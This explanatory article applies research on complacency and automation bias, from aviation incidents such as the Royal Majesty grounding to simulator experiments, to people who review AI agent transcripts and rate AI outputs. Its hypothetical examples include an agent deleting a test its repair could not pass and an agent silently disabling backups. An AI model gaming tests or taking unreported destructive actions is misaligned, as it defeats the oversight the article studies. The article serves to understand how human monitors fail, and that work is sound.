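# Complacency and automation bias in monitoring AI agents and rating AI outputs

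## What are complacency and automation bias?

Complacency and automation bias can both cause a person overseeing an automated system to fail to catch its mistakes. Complacency is checking the system less than the task requires, so that its faults go unnoticed. Automation bias is relying on the system's recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Both ideas come from research on pilots and other operators of older automation, and people now apply them to the oversight of AI.

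Imagine an engineer reviewing the record of 200 steps that an AI system took to repair a program. She reads the early steps closely, finds nothing wrong, skims from there on, and approves the work around step 90. She never sees that at step 143 the system deleted a test that its repair could not pass. Now imagine a doctor who grades medical answers for an AI company. His screen shows one short answer beside another AI model's verdict, which rates the answer correct with high confidence. The dose in the answer is wrong. He reads the whole answer, hesitates at the dose, and agrees with the verdict.

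The engineer was complacent, and the doctor showed automation bias. The difference affects what would help, because getting the engineer to read as far as step 143 might well have been enough, while the doctor had already read everything.

### Agents, transcripts and raters

The engineer was reviewing an AI *agent*, which is usually a language model with tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The *transcript* is the step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote and did. It can run to hundreds of steps, most of them routine, and it often includes the agent's own explanations of what it was doing.

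The doctor is a *rater*, a person who scores, compares or labels a model's outputs. AI companies use ratings to measure and train their models, so a rater's mistake can affect how a later model behaves. In a *pairwise comparison*, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This is often easier than scoring each answer, but it records only which answer the rater preferred, even when both are wrong.

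Engineers had names for similar jobs long before language models. In *supervisory control*, a machine runs a process while a person watches and stands ready to step in. In *decision support*, a *decision aid* gives a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommended action, and the person decides what to do. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, reproduces a 1997 scheme by Kaber and Endsley that makes the contrast fairly exact. For each of ten levels of automation, it lists who monitors the situation, generates the options, selects one and carries it out. Under decision support, the person and the computer both generate options, but the person selects one. Under supervisory control, the computer generates the options, selects one and carries it out, and the person only shares in the monitoring.

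Monitoring an agent is close to supervisory control. One difference is that someone reading a finished transcript can go back to earlier steps, which a pilot can't do during a flight. Rating an answer is closer to decision support, at least when the rater sees something that works as a recommendation, such as another model's verdict or even just the answer's confident tone. Some jobs combine the two. For example, when an agent pauses partway through a long task to ask whether it may run a command, the person supervising it now also has a recommendation to judge.

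### Where the two terms came from

The term "complacency" came into discussions of automation through aviation incident reports. In April 1976 NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which let anyone in the aviation system confidentially report an event that they thought had threatened safety. Staff removed the names before filing the reports. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months. They were already concerned that automation was bringing human problems whose potential for serious trouble people might not fully understand. One of their examples is a radar failure at the Miami air traffic control center that May. The data processing was down for five minutes. The indicator that tells controllers their display has frozen also failed, so the screens kept showing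 an apparently normal picture.

The reporting system defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted by Gawron). This definition combines an attitude (self-satisfaction) with a behavior (not watching), and the attitude has caused a lot of confusion since. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, lists concepts that various authors have equated with complacency, including overconfidence, a low index of suspicion, contentment and loss of situation awareness. Critics call complacency a folk model, meaning that it is so loosely defined that an investigator can find it anywhere.

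They have a point. If a crew crashed because nobody looked at an instrument, calling the crew complacent explains nothing more. Defining complacency by behavior avoids some of this problem, since one can at least observe how much a person checked. But that definition needs a standard for how much checking is enough. A person who rarely checks a nearly perfect system, and has other urgent work, may be dividing their attention sensibly, and it would be odd to call that a failure just because they eventually missed a fault.

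Automation bias is a newer term than complacency and comes from research on decision aids. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced it in a 1996 book chapter. By then cockpit computers were not only flying the plane but also calculating routes, spotting malfunctions and telling the crew what to do about them. Airlines and regulators had pushed for such systems to reduce human error, but Skitka argued in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the research that followed, that the aids might instead create new kinds of error. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced such errors to people who treat the aid's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for looking carefully and thinking the evidence through themselves. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one usually works well because the aid is right most of the time, so a person who follows its recommendations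 will also be right most of the time, with less effort.

### Omission and commission errors

Mosier and Skitka divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An *omission error* is failing to act on a problem because the automation did not point it out. A *commission error* is following an automated recommendation that is wrong. Suppose an operator has a row of gauges and a computer that announces when one needs attention. The operator makes an omission error by doing nothing when a gauge goes into the red and the computer gives no alert. Resetting the gauges because the computer calls for it, even though they all read normal, is a commission error.

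The same split applies to AI. A reviewer who relies on software to flag suspicious steps in a transcript may miss a bad step that the software failed to flag. The doctor who agreed with the wrong verdict, by contrast, followed a recommendation.

The older literature counts both kinds of error as automation bias, but omission errors look very much like complacency. In an omission error, something goes wrong, no alert comes, and the person is not watching closely enough to notice. The abstract of *Automation* says that automation bias does not result from a general tendency toward complacency, because people with an aid missed events that people without one caught. That comparison rules out inattention that would have occurred without automation. But complacency in the aviation sense is a reaction to automation, so the comparison cannot separate it from automation bias.

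Commission errors also include different kinds of behavior. Skitka's definition covers people who follow a directive without verifying it and people who follow it despite contrary indications. People in the second group may have looked at all the evidence and discounted it.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the two literatures, which had developed separately, and proposed an integrated model in which complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), instead distinguished the two by how the aid failed, linking automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice.

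The usage from here on is close to that of Wickens and colleagues, but it turns on what the person did:

- Complacency means too little checking.
- Automation bias means a biased decision about something that the system has presented.

An omission error therefore usually points to complacency, and a commission error to automation bias, but both can contribute to the same error. A rater who accepts a verdict without opening the evidence behind it has checked too little and has also relied on the verdict instead of their own judgment. If the rating is wrong, the error alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

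Writers on AI policy tend to use "automation bias" to cover complacency as well. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, includes a case study of Tesla under that term. But a driver in a car that steers itself is supervising a running system, and an aviation psychologist would probably have called a lapse in that supervision complacency.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

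The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* showed both failures. On the night of June 10, 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

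The trouble had started the day before, about 52 minutes after the ship left port, when the cable to its GPS antenna came apart. The cable ran where people could trip over it, but investigators could not establish why it failed, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading without correcting for wind or current. It chirped for about one second, like a wristwatch alarm. From then on, its three-inch-high screen displayed the letters SOL and DR, which meant that the receiver had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The autopilot took its position from this receiver and was not programmed to detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

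No officer noticed for more than 33 hours. The master had them plot the ship's position on the chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plotting verified nothing. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen SOL and DR, although they knew what the letters meant. The ship also carried an independent radio navigation receiver, a Loran-C, which showed the true position at the site of the grounding. The navigator and the chief officer said they had compared the two receivers from time to time, but the second officer said he had not, because he regarded the Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed. The NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks.

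This part of the story is complacency, which is understandable because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. An alarm for bad position data also never sounded. It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate and went off if they differed by more than 200 meters. Once the GPS had fallen back on dead reckoning too, both estimates came from the same compass and speed readings, so they were bound to agree. Taking the alarm's silence as proof that all was well was an omission error in Skitka's sense.

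By the second evening the ship was nearing land, and the officers began to encounter evidence of the ship's true position without having to look for it. At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from confirming it by eye, but he did not think he needed to because the displays showed the ship on its track. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes.

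The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and did not see the next buoy. He told the master he had seen it because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers that ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see.

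The investigators found that both men had shown a "decisionmaking bias" toward the electronic map, which gave a vivid and seemingly accurate picture of the ship on course. The second officer's case is a clear example of automation bias, because he acted on a wrong display despite contrary reports from his own lookouts. But the bias is inferred from his actions and from testimony after the fact. He may have weighed the reports against the map and rejected them, or he may hardly have taken them in. The NTSB drew on both lines of research, citing a 1993 paper on "automation-induced complacency" for the poor monitoring and Mosier and Skitka's chapter for the bias.

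Its finding of probable cause listed the officers' "overreliance" on automation first, followed by the company's training and the design of the bridge equipment. The GPS receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The ship also had a depth alarm. At its usual setting of 3 meters, it would have sounded several times before the ship struck, possibly as early as 40 minutes before. But it was set to zero, the setting for use in port, and nobody had noticed during a day and a half at sea.

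## When did people supervising older automation show each failure?

The *Royal Majesty* grounding was a single accident with one crew, so it can't show how often other officers would have missed the same fault, or whether these officers would have done better without a GPS receiver. To answer such questions, experimenters plant faults in a simulator and compare groups of people. The experiments below used flight simulators, radar displays and simulated control rooms, and none involved a language model or an AI agent.

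### Competing tasks and steady automation

An early attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory mostly failed. In the 1980s, plans for US air traffic control included computer aids that would point out upcoming problems and suggest solutions. Controllers who relied on these aids might become worse at catching their occasional failures. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested this for the Federal Aviation Administration in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*. Participants watched a simulated radar display for two hours, with or without an aid that flagged possible conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. People with the aid were slower to respond to the first failure, but they detected the conflicts about as well as people without it.

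These participants had nothing to do except watch the display, which is not how most operators work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people more to do. In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, participants used a joystick to keep a target centered and managed the plane's fuel, while an automated routine looked after the engine gauges. When a gauge went out of range, the routine was supposed to detect and fix the malfunction, and the participant had to step in if it didn't. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For the others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

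People working with constant reliability detected only 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while people working with variable reliability detected 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Averaged over the groups, the routine was equally reliable in both conditions, so better automation can't explain the gap. Perhaps people decide early how closely to watch a system and reconsider only when its behavior changes, but the detection rates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

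In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people caught nearly every failure, and it no longer mattered whether reliability was constant or variable. So the malfunctions were easy enough to see when people were looking. The result also explains why Thackray and Touchstone had found so little.

It is less clear that the busy participants did anything wrong. They had two other tasks that needed their hands and eyes, and monitoring the gauges was the only task that was already automated. The experiment shows that they checked the gauges too rarely to catch the faults, but it doesn't show that they should have checked more often.

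### The first failure

A routine that misses at least one malfunction in eight is also far less reliable than most real automation. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used a similar simulator but had the automation miss only one malfunction in a 30-minute session. Among people who had several tasks at once, only about half detected it, and they were less likely to detect it when it came late in the session. The data are thin because each participant contributes a single yes or no, but the setup is closer to supervising a system that almost always works.

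Researchers pay special attention to the *first failure*, the first fault a person meets after a run of correct performance. The psychologist Christopher Wickens argued in a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), that people handle this failure especially badly because it is totally unexpected. After it, they know that the system can fail. Consistent with this, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures in a simulated control room affected its users more strongly than experience of the aid working reliably.

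This makes the results of many experiments hard to apply to real work. If the automation fails a dozen times in an afternoon, the experimenter is mostly measuring people who have already been warned by an earlier failure. With a very reliable system, most users never get that warning. In the slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens gives the example of a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time across all users and never for the typical individual. When such a failure does occur, it is almost certainly the first that its user has seen.

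### Following wrong directions

The experiments on automation bias began with a different kind of fault. Here the automation told people to do something, and it was wrong.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave airline crews in a simulator contradictory signs of an engine fire during takeoff. Some crews had an electronic checklist that automatically sensed the state of the aircraft, and it recommended shutting down the number 1 engine. But the ordinary engine instruments indicated that number 1 was recovering and that number 2 was more badly damaged. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down number 1, compared with 25% of the crews with a paper checklist, so the situation was confusing enough to cause some of these errors even without automation. The crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less of the evidence before they acted.

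In the 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 professional airline pilots flew simulated flights alone. At several points the automation failed to carry out an instruction properly, for example by loading the wrong altitude, and gave no warning. The failures were visible on the pilots' displays, but the pilots missed 55% of them. The automation also gave a false warning of an engine fire, and every pilot who received it shut down the engine, even though the other engine indicators contradicted the warning.

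The pilots apparently thought they had confirmed the fire warning. In a questionnaire afterward, they indicated that such a message would not by itself be enough to establish that an engine was on fire, and many of them remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. Obeying a doubtful warning could be a reasonable gamble, since a plane can usually fly with one engine shut down and ignoring a real fire might be fatal, but the pilots didn't describe their decision that way.

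Another problem with the 55% figure is that all the pilots had the automation, so nobody could tell how many of the same events they would have missed without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick added that comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), and Skitka also described it in her report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to follow a moving circle with a joystick, press a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and respond when any of four gauges went into the red. For half of them, a monitoring aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The aid gave no notice of six of the 100 events and made a wrong recommendation for six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid might make both kinds of mistake but that the other instruments were always accurate.

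Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it gave no notice of, or 41%. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. This is strong evidence that having the aid caused the misses. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

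The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It was right 94% of the time, both in noticing events and in recommending actions, but their average estimates were 81% and 82%. They thought it was wrong almost one time in five, and they had gauges in front of them that they knew to be accurate.

I think the incentives matter here too.

A student who missed a gauge event faced no penalty, since the gauge returned to its normal range after ten seconds. Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it, because they did much better when the aid was right. A student who wanted a good total score for little effort could reasonably have followed the aid. But the airline pilots had much more training and a more realistic task, so low stakes are unlikely to be the only explanation.

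Since omission errors are usually a sign of complacency, these experiments are evidence for both complacency and automation bias. The students also did worse when the aid was wrong than when it gave no notice, which raises the question of whether wrong advice is generally more harmful.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

Wickens and colleagues tested this directly in their 2015 experiment. In earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice, people might have expected one kind of error more than the other. Wickens and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at the first failure, when nobody expected either kind.

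Their participants ran a simulation of an environmental control process. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulation of this kind, called AutoCAMS, in which an automated life-support system keeps the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity of a space capsule within range. When something breaks, an alarm comes on and the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. An aid can display a diagnosis. To verify it, the operator has to click open two to four readings, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. The hardest faults take more work to verify.

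In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, two groups had a decision aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group no advice and the other group wrong advice. A third group worked without an aid throughout. While the aid was correct, it made people's diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. When it failed, speed, accuracy and workload all got worse. Missing advice slowed people down and modestly reduced their accuracy, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues concluded that automation bias is a more serious problem than complacency.

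Earlier research on alarms had pointed in a similar direction, since false alarms tend to do more harm than missed ones. That is partly because people start to ignore real alarms after hearing too many false ones, which can't explain a result from the very first failure.

Missing advice is probably not a fair test of complacency. If a diagnosis has appeared on every previous trial, the operator can fairly easily notice when it is missing, and then knows they have to work out the problem themselves. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* and the people watching gauges for Parasuraman and colleagues had no such prompt. Their whole difficulty was noticing a fault in a process that otherwise seemed to be running normally.

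Taking away the advice is a better test of how well people cope when they suddenly have to do a job themselves again. Wickens's NASA talk says they might cope badly because they don't notice that anything is wrong, don't understand the current state of the system, or have lost the skill to do the job by hand. The first is less likely when the advice has obviously disappeared, so the delay could easily come from the other two. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, found that people were significantly worse at diagnosing and managing faults the first time they lost an aid.

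A fairer test would let a fault develop without any alarm and record who noticed it. Anyone who missed the fault couldn't diagnose it, so accuracy could fall sharply. If only half noticed it, as in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, complacency might be at least as damaging as automation bias.

Similarly, a participant who accepts a wrong diagnosis may never have opened the readings needed to check it. Manzey and colleagues treat this as a form of automation bias that corresponds directly to complacency. In two earlier studies from their laboratory, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked it properly. Researchers can detect this by recording which readings people open. Some of the harm from wrong advice therefore probably comes from too little checking.

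The 2015 experiment is good evidence that wrong advice does more harm than missing advice, at least when people can easily see that advice is missing, but it doesn't show which failure is worse in general. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when its confidence is low, and their result suggests that a system may do better to withhold a poor guess.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

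How much of a person's job an aid does also affects what happens when it fails. Researchers call this the *degree of automation*. It is higher when the automation reaches later stages of the job, which run from gathering information to interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It is also higher when the automation does more of the work at any one stage. Wickens illustrates this with systems that help pilots avoid collisions. A simple one displays all nearby aircraft, and a more automated one displays only the most threatening. At the stage of choosing an action, a system might offer the pilot a choice between climbing and turning left, or just order a climb.

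Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarize and defend a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. A higher degree of automation was associated with better performance and lower workload while the automation worked, but with worse performance when it failed. People with more automation also tended to understand the situation less well. Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

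Few of the original experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and correlated the ranks. On this scale, 1 means that performance always rose with the degree of automation and −1 that it always fell. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure. These averages measure how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much.

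The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared aids that only interpreted information with aids that also recommended or took an action, with averages of 0.68 and −0.90. This suggests that people are better prepared to take over if they have been choosing the actions themselves. But the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

The meta-analysis is better evidence about automation that stops working than about automation that gives wrong advice. In its main comparison, "failure" meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand, which resembles missing advice. The meta-analysis counted errors from following wrong advice separately, as signs that a person had lost track of the situation. It would therefore be too broad to summarize the results as showing that more automation helps more when it is right and hurts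 more when it is wrong.

Experiments disagree about whether people are misled more by aids that do more of the task. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots flew a simulator in icing conditions. One aid indicated whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended how to respond. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than they had without an aid, even though they could feel from the motion of the plane that something didn't fit. The harm was greater with the aid that made recommendations. But when Manzey and colleagues gave engineering students three versions of an aid in AutoCAMS, ranging from a diagnosis alone to a fully automatic repair, complacency and automation bias did not depend on the version. The students did have difficulty returning to manual control, but only with the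 most automated version.

In the NASA talk, Wickens describes an experiment that comes closer to supervising something that acts by itself. Participants had to get a simulated robotic arm around obstacles. Some steered it by hand, some steered with a line showing the recommended path, and some watched an autopilot follow that line. The automation worked perfectly for six trials. On the seventh it had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning for nearby hazards also failed. Performance had been best with the autopilot on the earlier trials, but on this one the people supervising it did worst at keeping the arm away from the table and the zone around it. People steering along the line themselves did not do much worse than people steering entirely by hand.

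Researchers dispute whether any of this holds for experts at work. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) studied licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, varying the degree of automation that helped the crews carry out procedures. More automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. It had none of the predicted effects on workload or on how the crews handled failures.

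Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant broke, but the automated procedure system kept working. They also objected that each condition had only eight crews, and pointed out that the operators' ratings did follow the predicted pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and stood by their doubts.

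The objection about the valve seems right. An aid that is working properly ought to help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation might well help more. But if the experiment wasn't a proper test, it also isn't evidence that the lumberjack effect applies to experts. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the evidence from complex simulations ambiguous.

### The conditions that produce each failure

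Competing tasks have the strongest evidence as a cause of complacency, because complacency nearly disappeared when Parasuraman and colleagues removed them. Constant reliability made complacency worse only when people had other tasks to do. An inconspicuous fault also seems likely to matter a great deal, but it is harder to say how much because the evidence comes from comparing experiments with different tasks and participants.

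Automation bias can occur only when there is a recommendation to accept, and it seems to depend less on surprise. Skitka's students knew from the start that the aid could be wrong, and their low estimates of its reliability suggest that they had noticed some of its errors. They still followed most of its bad recommendations. Experience of one kind of failure may not protect against the other. In a 24-person experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*), people who had experienced missed alarms during training later made fewer omission errors but no fewer commission errors.

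These experiments don't show whether people would follow wrong advice as often if they had nothing else to do. The pilots were flying a plane, the students were tracking a circle, and AutoCAMS includes two side tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor the gauges with no other task, but none of these studies did the same with wrong advice. For a rater who has one answer on the screen and plenty of time to judge it, that missing experiment would matter most.

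## How does the integrated model explain both failures?

Parasuraman and Manzey trace both failures mainly to attention. In their 2010 model, someone who watches a process too little and someone who accepts bad advice may both have given too little attention to the information that would have exposed the fault. They drew on research with pilots, process operators and users of decision aids, so anyone who applies the model to AI agents is extrapolating.

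### From complacency potential to an error

The model starts with *complacency potential*, a person's tendency to be less attentive when working with a particular automated system. This tendency is stronger when the system is reliable and behaves consistently. It also depends on the person's characteristics, such as their attitude to technology, and on their past experience with the system. A programmer might therefore have a low complacency potential with a new agent and a high one with the spelling checker she has used for years.

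Whether complacency potential leads to a lapse depends on how much else the person has to do and on their state at the time, such as how tired or motivated they are. This fits the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people caught nearly every failure when they had only the gauges to watch.

When a lapse occurs, attention can be either reduced or selective. Reduced attention means looking less often or at fewer things. With selective attention, a person may look quite often but take in only part of the evidence, perhaps the part that agrees with the system's report. Either way, they understand less of what is going on, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness.

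The evidence for this link is not very strong. Wickens says that in the 2014 meta-analysis the loss of situation awareness at higher degrees of automation was significant but weak, and that the correlation doesn't establish causation.

A loss of awareness does no harm as long as the automation works. When the automation fails, the kind of error the operator makes depends largely on how it fails. Suppose an operator has not looked at the pressure readings for 20 minutes. If the pressure starts to drop and no alarm sounds, he does nothing, which is an omission error. If the system instead reports a blocked valve when the real problem is a leak, he orders the wrong repair, which is a commission error. He was equally inattentive in both cases, which is how one model can explain both failures.

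### A month of reviewing an agent

The model also has two feedback loops that change a person's complacency potential over time. When a person checks less and nothing bad seems to happen, their complacency potential rises, which Parasuraman and Manzey call *learned carelessness*. When they experience a failure, it falls again.

A programmer might review one job by a coding agent every working day for a month. In the first week she reads each transcript in full and reruns the tests herself, and everything is fine. In the second week she has a deadline of her own, so she starts skipping steps that look routine. Everything still seems fine, and she saves an hour a day. After the deadline she keeps skipping them, because reading every step now feels like a waste of time.

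On day 12 the agent changes a setting that turns off the nightly backups. The change appears in the transcript, but nothing flags it, and she makes an omission error by skimming past it and approving the job. As far as she knows, the job went well, so it makes her a little more careless, just as a correct job would have.

Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of its jobs and she reviews 20 jobs in the month. If she catches every mistake, the chance that she finds at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If she reads so little that she catches only half of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. These numbers are invented, but a person who checks less will generally be less likely to discover a mistake that would lead them to check more, unless the missed mistakes cause visible trouble later.

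On day 17 she needs a backup and finds that there isn't one, so for the next few days she goes back to reading every step. The 2012 experiments by Manzey and colleagues support this part of the model, since failures affected people more strongly than reliable use did. But with a good agent, uneventful days far outnumber failures, so many small increases in carelessness may still outweigh an occasional large decrease.

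On day 20 the agent wrongly reports that a folder is unused and recommends deleting it. If the scare with the backups lowered the programmer's complacency potential with this agent, she should now be more careful about everything it does, including what it recommends. But in an experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, experience of missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors. The programmer might likewise search carefully for unreported changes and still accept the agent's account of the folder. A single complacency potential for each system doesn't easily explain this difference, although the experiment had only 24 participants, too few to settle the question.

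A bad experience can also make people too suspicious. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes reject its advice even though it does better than they do. If the programmer started rejecting most of the agent's good work, she would no longer be complacent, but she still wouldn't be reviewing it well.

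### What the model leaves out

Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping. Their model doesn't support describing them as separate mechanisms, one for monitoring and another for decisions, or as the same thing, since an overlap leaves room for some automation bias unrelated to inattention.

The model doesn't cover that remainder, which includes people who follow a recommendation after weighing the evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues call this *strong* automation bias. They call it *weak* when a person never consults contrary evidence that was readily available. They say the weak kind resembles complacency, so the integrated model mostly explains weak automation bias.

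There is some evidence from work with AI that the strong kind exists. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated percentages of tumor cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts dropped their own estimate for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved the result 29 times, but 38 times they gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one. The experts had already made their own estimates, so a simple failure to look can't explain these switches.

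It is harder to call the switches biased. Anyone who defers to a good adviser will sometimes exchange a right answer for a wrong one, and the experiment didn't control for how confident the experts were in their own estimates. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is excessive depends on how good the system really is, not on confidence. That is right, but it means judging all the switches together, and 38 against 29 is a fairly narrow margin.

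They also describe a study by Klingbeil and others that has a clearer comparison. Participants in a trust game judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, and then some of them received advice. Of those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. Advice labeled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. These participants had already used the evidence to reach a judgment, so inattention is an unlikely explanation.

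Other cases are in between. A person can look straight at contrary evidence and not take it in. Manzey and colleagues list this as a possible source of commission errors, along with failing to check and discounting what one finds. The model can explain this because people can look at something without attending to it.

The model also leaves out people who don't know enough to check. A reviewer who has never worked with databases might read every line of a dangerous database change without recognizing the danger, and more attention wouldn't help. Task difficulty can have a milder effect of the same kind. In the 2025 experiments reported in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants who sorted shapes with an automated aid sought its help more often and were more influenced by it when the task was difficult. That may be sensible if the aid is better at the task than they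 are.

Finally, it is unclear how far the model explains automation bias in people doing a single task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in single tasks such as looking for cancer in medical images and interpreting electrocardiograms. The single task may have been demanding enough to overload people, which is plausible for a difficult scan. If automation bias also occurred in easy tasks without time pressure, attention would be a much less convincing explanation.

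### Is complacency a folk model?

Some critics think that the model starts from a bad concept. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a loosely defined folk model. They made three complaints about such models:

- They replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure.
- No evidence can prove them wrong. If every missed fault counts as a sign of complacency, no missed fault can count against it.
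- People apply them to situations that they were never meant to cover.

Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to concentrate less on uncertain states of mind and more on what people actually do.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending three concepts that these critics had attacked in this and an earlier paper: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support all three, and that researchers can measure them through behavior, physiological signals and people's own reports. They also rejected the charge that the concepts can't be proved wrong. They said the critics had misdescribed their framework for designing automated systems, which the critics had mocked as "abracadabra".

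Complacency is not among the three concepts in that list. The reply therefore defends some parts of the later integrated model, such as situation awareness, but does little to defend complacency itself.

The 2010 model addresses the first complaint fairly well. It divides complacency into a tendency, a lapse of attention, a loss of awareness and an error, which researchers can at least try to measure separately. The second complaint is harder to dismiss, because nobody can observe complacency potential directly. If someone with little to do misses a fault, a defender of the model can always say their complacency potential must have been very high. To avoid this, researchers need to make predictions about checking before they know who made an error. For example, people should check less after a long run of good performance, and those who check least should miss the most faults. If careful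 and careless checkers missed equally many, that would count against the model. Researchers also need a standard for how much checking is enough, as the psychologist Neville Moray argued.

The third complaint applies to any use of the model for AI agents, because people may well check a finished transcript differently from how they monitor a row of gauges.

### Rival models

The integrated model is a diagram of causes without numbers, so it can't predict how much less a person will check after 50 good trials than after 10. Several other models are more exact, though they usually cover less.

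*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer simulation of an operator. Connectionist models represent learning as gradual changes in the strength of connections between simple units. This one reproduced the basic complacency effect and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and periodically returning control to the operator. If it is right, people might become complacent through ordinary learning, without a separate attitude such as overtrust. That would be simpler than the account by Parasuraman and Manzey, who described both failures as responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system". But researchers already knew of all four effects when they built the simulation, and all four concern monitoring, so it is a rival explanation of complacency more than of automation bias.

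Wickens uses a model of where people look, called SEEV after its four terms. In simplified form, it scores each place that a person might look:

score = salience − effort + expectancy + value

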